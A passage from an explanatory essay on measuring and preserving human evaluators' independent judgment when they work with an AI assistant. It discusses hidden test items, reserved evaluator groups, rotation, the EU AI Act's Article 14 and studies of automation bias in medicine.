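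Evaluators may also try harder if they know they are being tested. If the employer hides the assistant's verdict only on test items, evaluators will soon recognise those items. The employer could hide it on some ordinary items as well, which would also give evaluators more practice.

Test results are more reliable for a team than for one person. An evaluator whose true accuracy is 70% will usually score between 61% and 79% on 100 items, so a fall of ten points could easily be chance. A team of 20 with the same true accuracy would usually average between 68% and 72% if each member answered 100 different items. The employer could detect a modest change across the team in a month, but would need much longer to identify which evaluators had changed.

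The correct answers used to test evaluators have to come from a source other than the model. Possible sources are flaws that the employer planted, cases that later events settled, and verdicts from experts who did not consult the model. If the model helped prepare the answer key, an evaluator who had absorbed the model's mistakes could get a perfect score.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* is only loosely related to this proposal. In the experiment, the AI withheld advice on two of six decisions, and the researchers then measured how readily people accepted advice on two more. The session took about 15 minutes, and the researchers withheld advice to see how doing so affected later acceptance, not to test unaided skill. The study therefore can't show how often evaluators need to work alone, or whether working alone preserves their judgment over months.

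Feedback on the test items could also teach evaluators when to trust the assistant. The feedback should include some of the assistant's failures, because seeing a perfect record can make people more likely to accept its first mistake. An item is no longer a fair test once evaluators know its answer, so the employer will need a steady supply of new items.

### Reserved evaluators and rotation

An employer could also keep a group of evaluators who never consult the model, as a comparison for when everyone's scores change at once. Suppose evaluators who use the model used to catch 70% of its mistakes when tested without its help and now catch 60%, while the comparison group has fallen from 70% to 67%. Harder test items or heavier workloads could explain the three-point fall that both groups share. The model is a plausible cause of the other seven points if the employer assigned people to the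 groups at random.

The reserved group could also recheck a random sample of the other group's work. If they looked only at items the first evaluators found suspicious, they would never see the mistakes those evaluators and the assistant had both missed.

Keeping such a group separate would be difficult. Its members may use the same model at home, discuss verdicts with colleagues, or spend all day reading the model's answers. They will probably also work more slowly without assistance. A small group may be affordable, but anyone who replaced a departing member would probably have used AI for years.

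Under rotation, everyone alternates between periods with and without the assistant, so the whole team shares the burden of working without it. The drift model described earlier suggests that halving exposure to the assistant removes only about a third of the drift. In that model, the evaluator under constant advice drifted from 40 to 60, halfway to the assistant's 80. If the assistant is absent in every other round, its average pull halves, but the evaluator still settles at about 53.

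The best support for rotation is indirect evidence from *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, in which people kept more of their own way of judging when they received advice less often. But they received advice only on the cases where it would be most useful, so the experiment doesn't show that alternating whole weeks with and without advice would work as well. Rotating evaluators between different assistants would be an even weaker safeguard if the assistants share the same errors.

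### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output, and to disregard that output or stop the system.

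These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as education and criminal proceedings, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An assistant that helps rate a chatbot's answers would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 will not cover many AI evaluators.

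Article 14 comes closer to requiring independent judgment for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, except in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this disproportionate. If each checker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only 1% of false matches will pass both checks, but 19% of true ones will be rejected. However, both checkers start with the same match from the same system, so the AI may influence both of them, and far more than 1% of false matches could then pass.

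### Does awareness help?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the awareness requirement will do much by itself, because providers may treat it as a duty to display a notice. The Act also places the duty on providers, while deployers, the organisations that use the system, control many causes of over-reliance, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the responsibility, but the Act does not explicitly require this.

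The duty would also be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves that someone relied too much on an AI, because a person can make the same mistake alone. People also often disagree about what the correct decision would have been, such as when judging whether a hiring process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who review how the oversight worked, including how long overseers spent on each decision.

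Experiments give little reason to think that awareness alone protects judgment. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment, a general warning about AI error did not significantly reduce the bias that people carried over. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors with AI training received either flawed or error-free advice from a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The newsletter attributes this gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI. The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to bad advice, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

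Experience helps, but it does not remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

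Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's upcoming technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, so that the requirements can change with the evidence. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require this for every high-risk system, given the cost. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14. An employer that wants to go beyond a notice could use test items that people judge without AI advice, which would provide repeated measurements instead of relying on a single disputed decision.
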